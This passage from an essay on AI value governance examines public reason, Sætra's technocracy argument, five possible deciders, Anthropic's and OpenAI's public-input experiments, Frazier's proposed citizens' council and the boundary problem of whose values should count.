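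A defender of public reason can answer that the test is what people could accept as free equals, not what they happen to accept, so the breadwinner rule always failed it. This defends the principle, but officials in the 1950s would still have approved the rule. Benton proposes auditing a society's moral norms in every generation. The paper leaves open how to do this, but calls for social scientists and especially philosophers to take part. Philosophers also belong to their generation, however, so an audit would be more likely to find a blind spot if it included people whom the current rules burden.

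Benton also points out that public reason works only among societies that accept freedom of conscience. It may help Dutch citizens argue about a Dutch model, but it gives a liberal democracy and a theocracy no common starting point.

### People choose the ends and machines choose the means

The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra has examined a much more radical division of labour. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, starts from three premises:

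1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. The society should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In certain areas, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

It seems to follow that AI should have the power to choose and enact policies in those areas. Sætra didn't think the AI of 2020 was capable of this. He asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box" that nobody understands but that has beaten human experts in rigorous tests. He calls the defence shallow partly because it leaves out bias, privacy and individual freedom. It concentrates on five political objections, and he has a reply to each:

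- **People need politics to live well.** Most citizens already take little part in it, and a debate about basic values might be easier to join than one about the details of tax law.
- **A government without participation isn't legitimate.** Citizens would still set the goals, and they could help to design the algorithms. Sætra cites WeBuildAI, in which people affected by a food donation service helped to design its algorithm, and the service became both more efficient and fairer in their eyes.
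- **Computers shouldn't make decisions that affect people's lives.** Taken literally, this would rule out driverless cars and even brake assistance.
- **Nobody could understand the decisions.** Politicians don't follow all of their economists' calculations either, and they can judge a policy by its results.
- **Nobody would be accountable.** The law could hold the system's producers responsible, or a human council that oversees it.

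Under Sætra's conditions, people must keep democratic control of the society's fundamental goals, monitor the system for bias, and have a backup in case it fails or they change their minds. He notes that many models trained on normal behaviour became unreliable during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The weak point is the line between ends and means. A council could declare that it values equal treatment, but this can mean conflicting requirements for a fraud model. If the AI picks one, it makes a moral choice that the council was supposed to make. If the council picks one, it also has to settle which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow, which is much of what politicians argue about now. Sætra agrees that technical questions are political, but this weakens his reply about legitimacy, because citizens who set only the goals wouldn't control the choices that determine who gets investigated.

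The first premise also assumes that a society can find its values before it judges policies, but people often discover what they value by looking at a policy. Citizens could revise the goals as they saw the results, though they would need to understand the policies well enough to object to them.

Judging an algorithm by its results works better for a tax system than for a decision about a single claimant. An opaque algorithm might reduce both fraud and wrongful investigations across a city and still wrong one woman, who couldn't find out why. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity can make rule by algorithm illegitimate, but only because it leads governments to violate people's rights or fail in their obligations to them. On that view, secrecy may be harmless when an algorithm times traffic lights but not when it stops someone's benefits.

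Sætra doesn't present his defence as a plan to follow. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that government always mixes technocracy with democracy, but advises against going "all out". According to a University of Oslo article, he thinks people who care about human involvement in politics may need better arguments for it. His paper is most useful as a test of those arguments. Anyone who defends democracy only because it produces good policies would have to give it up if the box produced better ones.

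### Five possible deciders

Even if citizens keep control of the goals, somebody has to speak for them. The table compares five candidates.

| Decider | What gives it authority | What it knows | Whom it leaves out | How people can contest its decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature and constitutional court | Elections and the constitution | Competing public interests and legal rights, but often little about models | Residents without a vote, and minorities too small to win one | Elections, lawsuits, constitutional amendment |
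| Expert body | Its members' knowledge, and the government that appointed them | Evidence, law and moral arguments | Affected people without credentials | Public criticism, or persuading the government to ignore its advice |
| Developer | Ownership and contracts | How the system works and where it fails | People the system affects who aren't customers | Complaints, changing supplier, regulation |
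| Public, through surveys | Equal weight for each respondent | Many people's first reactions | People outside the sample, and views the questions don't allow for | Usually only by running another survey |
| Randomly selected citizens | An equal chance of selection, and a mandate from whoever set up the panel | What ordinary people think after hearing evidence | Groups too small to be sure of a seat | Whatever appeal the founding rules allow |

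Legislatures have the clearest claim to make rules that bind people who disagree, since voters can remove their members. But elections cover hundreds of issues at once, and hardly anyone chooses a party for its views on false-positive rates. Constitutional courts can protect people who are outvoted, though usually only after someone sues. Courts are better at saying where a policy goes too far than at choosing its goal. For example, the SyRI judges struck down a law without deciding how the Netherlands should look for fraud.

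Many people would rather rely on experts. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, and cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. But trusting experts' knowledge doesn't mean giving them the authority to decide. A patient may accept a surgeon's estimate of the risks and still want to decide for herself whether to have the operation.

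Developers know their systems best, and they can say that customers agree to the terms. That argument is fair for a novelist who can switch to another writing assistant, but not for a welfare claimant who never chose the model her city uses. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A system can serve its developer and buyer perfectly and still fail the people it judges. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least chance to correct the model.

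Surveys and citizens' panels are both used to represent public opinion. A representative survey records what people think now, while a panel shows what a small group thinks after weeks of evidence and argument. The panel's judgement is better informed but less typical as a result, so a resident who hasn't heard the evidence may wonder why people who no longer think like her should speak for her.

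Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, thinks the public should define values and priorities while experts carry them out. He mentions citizens' assemblies on AI in Snohomish and Utah, and says that Taiwan's digital consultations and related reforms raised trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016, so we can't tell from these figures how much the consultations contributed. His division of labour has the same weakness as Sætra's.

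The public's say in which values count depends largely on whether its input can change anything. According to *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, participation under technocracy is shallow and one-way, and experts take demands for more of it as a sign that they haven't explained the policy well enough.

### Public input at AI companies

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that the models learn to follow. In 2023, it ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project to find out what the American public would put in one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they ran it.

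A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't match it by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without the screening had problems with the data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But by that figure, the screening may have excluded a large minority, who could well have had different worries.

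The participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an assistant that can send emails could report a crime, so the same proposal would now raise a moral question.

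To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. They gave each statement a score:

score = P(agree, in group A) × P(agree, in group B)

Like the Nash product, this favours options that neither side rejects. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included, so one that 85% of each group supported would fall just short. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one would score only 0.475, even though nearly 80% of all participants supported it. The threshold was much more demanding than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

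It protected only minorities large enough to form a voting group, though. If 50 disabled participants in a group of 700 objected to a statement that everyone else supported, the group's agreement would still be about 93%, and the statement would pass easily.

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, because they wanted to change as little as possible about the training. They admit that no cut-off was objectively correct. They also merged similar statements by hand so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because many people had suggested it.

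Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias in tests covering nine social dimensions and did equally well at language and maths. Asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively, while the other refused to answer. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the model did what the participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow any particular principle in their constitutions.

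The participants wrote most of the statements and decided which were popular, which gave them more control than a questionnaire would. But the researchers chose who could take part, which statements to remove and how much support a statement needed. Their method also ends with testing a model and doesn't require the developer to release it, so the developer kept the final decision.

OpenAI gave the public a narrower task when it sought help reviewing its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but didn't review the Model Spec itself.

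OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the model had also been trained on human preference data and could have predicted people's choices from that training even where the document was vague.

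Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of them, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers had some good reasons not to copy the rankings directly. Someone comparing two answers about an election sees only that conversation, and may not consider that a campaign could use the same permission to send millions of persuasive messages. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It acknowledges that such a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

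OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept, so its claim that projects like this help to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves is too strong. The company did change its rules in response to the project, and it published the participants' data, so outsiders can at least compare its decisions with the evidence.

In 2026, Anthropic invited religious leaders and theologians to its headquarters in San Francisco. According to an editorial in The New Indian Express, staff asked them how to guide Claude's moral and spiritual development so that it could answer users' ethical questions. The company chose the guests. The editorial mentions no resulting change to Claude and no promise to follow the advice, so Anthropic presumably kept the final decision here too.

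Religious leaders may know things that a survey would miss, such as how a tradition has handled conflicts between honesty and kindness over many centuries. That knowledge does not by itself give them authority over other people. A bishop can represent a church's teaching, but many of the church's members may disagree with it. If a company invites only religious leaders to a meeting, nobody there speaks for people without a religion.

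### A proposal for a citizens' council

In all three cases, a company asked for advice and remained free to reject it. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a body with more power over developers, a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

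Council members would choose from constitutions drafted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check the drafts for risks and evaluate models trained on them. Each choice would last two years, and the next council could keep, amend or replace it. Developers could ignore the council if they were willing to give up the contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks large companies and other buyers would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

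The proposal has some clear advantages over the companies' experiments. A developer would lose money by ignoring the council's decision, and members would have time to learn about the subject. Choosing three constitutions would also mean the country doesn't have to agree on one.

But whoever prepares the options can strongly influence the choice. Experts from government and industry would compile the training material, and the companies could submit polished drafts long before a group of welfare claimants had collected 100,000 signatures. Developers would also choose which of the three constitutions to adopt, so if even one were undemanding, they could pick it and avoid the stricter two.

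A council of 100 is also small. If the selection were purely random, a group that makes up 1% of the population, or more than three million Americans, would have a 37% chance of getting no seat (0.99¹⁰⁰). Frazier wants a representative group, so the organisers could reserve places by age, region or income, but they couldn't do that for every characteristic that might matter. Since nobody elects the members, voters couldn't remove them for a bad decision and would have to wait for the next council or persuade Congress to change the scheme.

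Frazier calls this a brief sketch and expects it to have flaws. A trial could at least test whether two councils that heard the same evidence would choose similar constitutions. If they chose very different ones, it would be hard to claim that either council had found the considered view of the American public.

### Who belongs to "the society"?

The council would consist of Americans, although people all over the world use American models. Whoever decides acts on behalf of some group, and someone has to define that group before anyone votes, answers a survey or enters a lottery. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Voting can't solve it, because a vote on who may vote already needs a list of voters.

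Accurate polls of people's moral values don't settle whose values should count. Suppose an American company builds a language model, and a welfare ministry in another country uses it to advise officials on claims. Suppose also that 40% of Americans, 60% of the other country's residents and only 20% of its claimants think the model should count the help a claimant could get from her relatives. By majority opinion, the model should count that help if the residents decide, but not if Americans or the claimants do.

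The Americans' claim is the weakest. They have some responsibility for what their companies export, but this doesn't entitle them to decide what relatives owe each other abroad. It is more plausible that everyone affected should have a say, which would certainly include the claimants. But taxpayers and relatives are affected too, and who is affected depends partly on what the ministry decides. If it counts relatives' help, it affects thousands of brothers and aunts whom it would otherwise leave alone, so nobody could list everyone entitled to a say until the decision had been made.

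Another answer is that the people subject to a government's decisions should decide which values count. This seems best for the ministry, which can stop a resident's payments whether or not she agrees, and so owes her a justification and a way to object. These people include some outside the existing electorate. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants most often, and people without Dutch nationality can't vote in the national elections that shape welfare law.

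Local control also needs limits. Gabriel argues that governing a territory doesn't give someone the right to decide how AI is used there, and that designers may need to build in constraints against oppression even where oppression is popular. If the ministry asked the model to find members of a persecuted religion, the company should refuse, even if 90% of residents approved. The company can refuse to take part in persecution as a matter of conscience, but deciding how much a brother's help should count would make it part of another country's government, which requires far more authority.

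Companies don't draw this line when they consult the public. Huang and colleagues recommend defining the relevant public explicitly, and they defined theirs as American adults. That was honest, but it gives their constitution no special standing in a ministry in another country. OpenAI consulted people in more countries, but only those who could read English. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules higher in its hierarchy, and customers' instructions can't override the highest ones.

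A ministry could recover some control for its residents. It could test the model on local cases, publish its own instructions to the model, require the company to give notice before changing it, and let officials overrule the model's advice. It could also run a model whose parameters anyone can download and retrain it on local principles, although retraining might not remove all of the original developer's choices. Claimants would still depend on the ministry to bargain for them. A claimant who thought the model was wrong about families like hers would have to convince her government, which would then have to convince a company that she cannot vote out or refuse to deal with.
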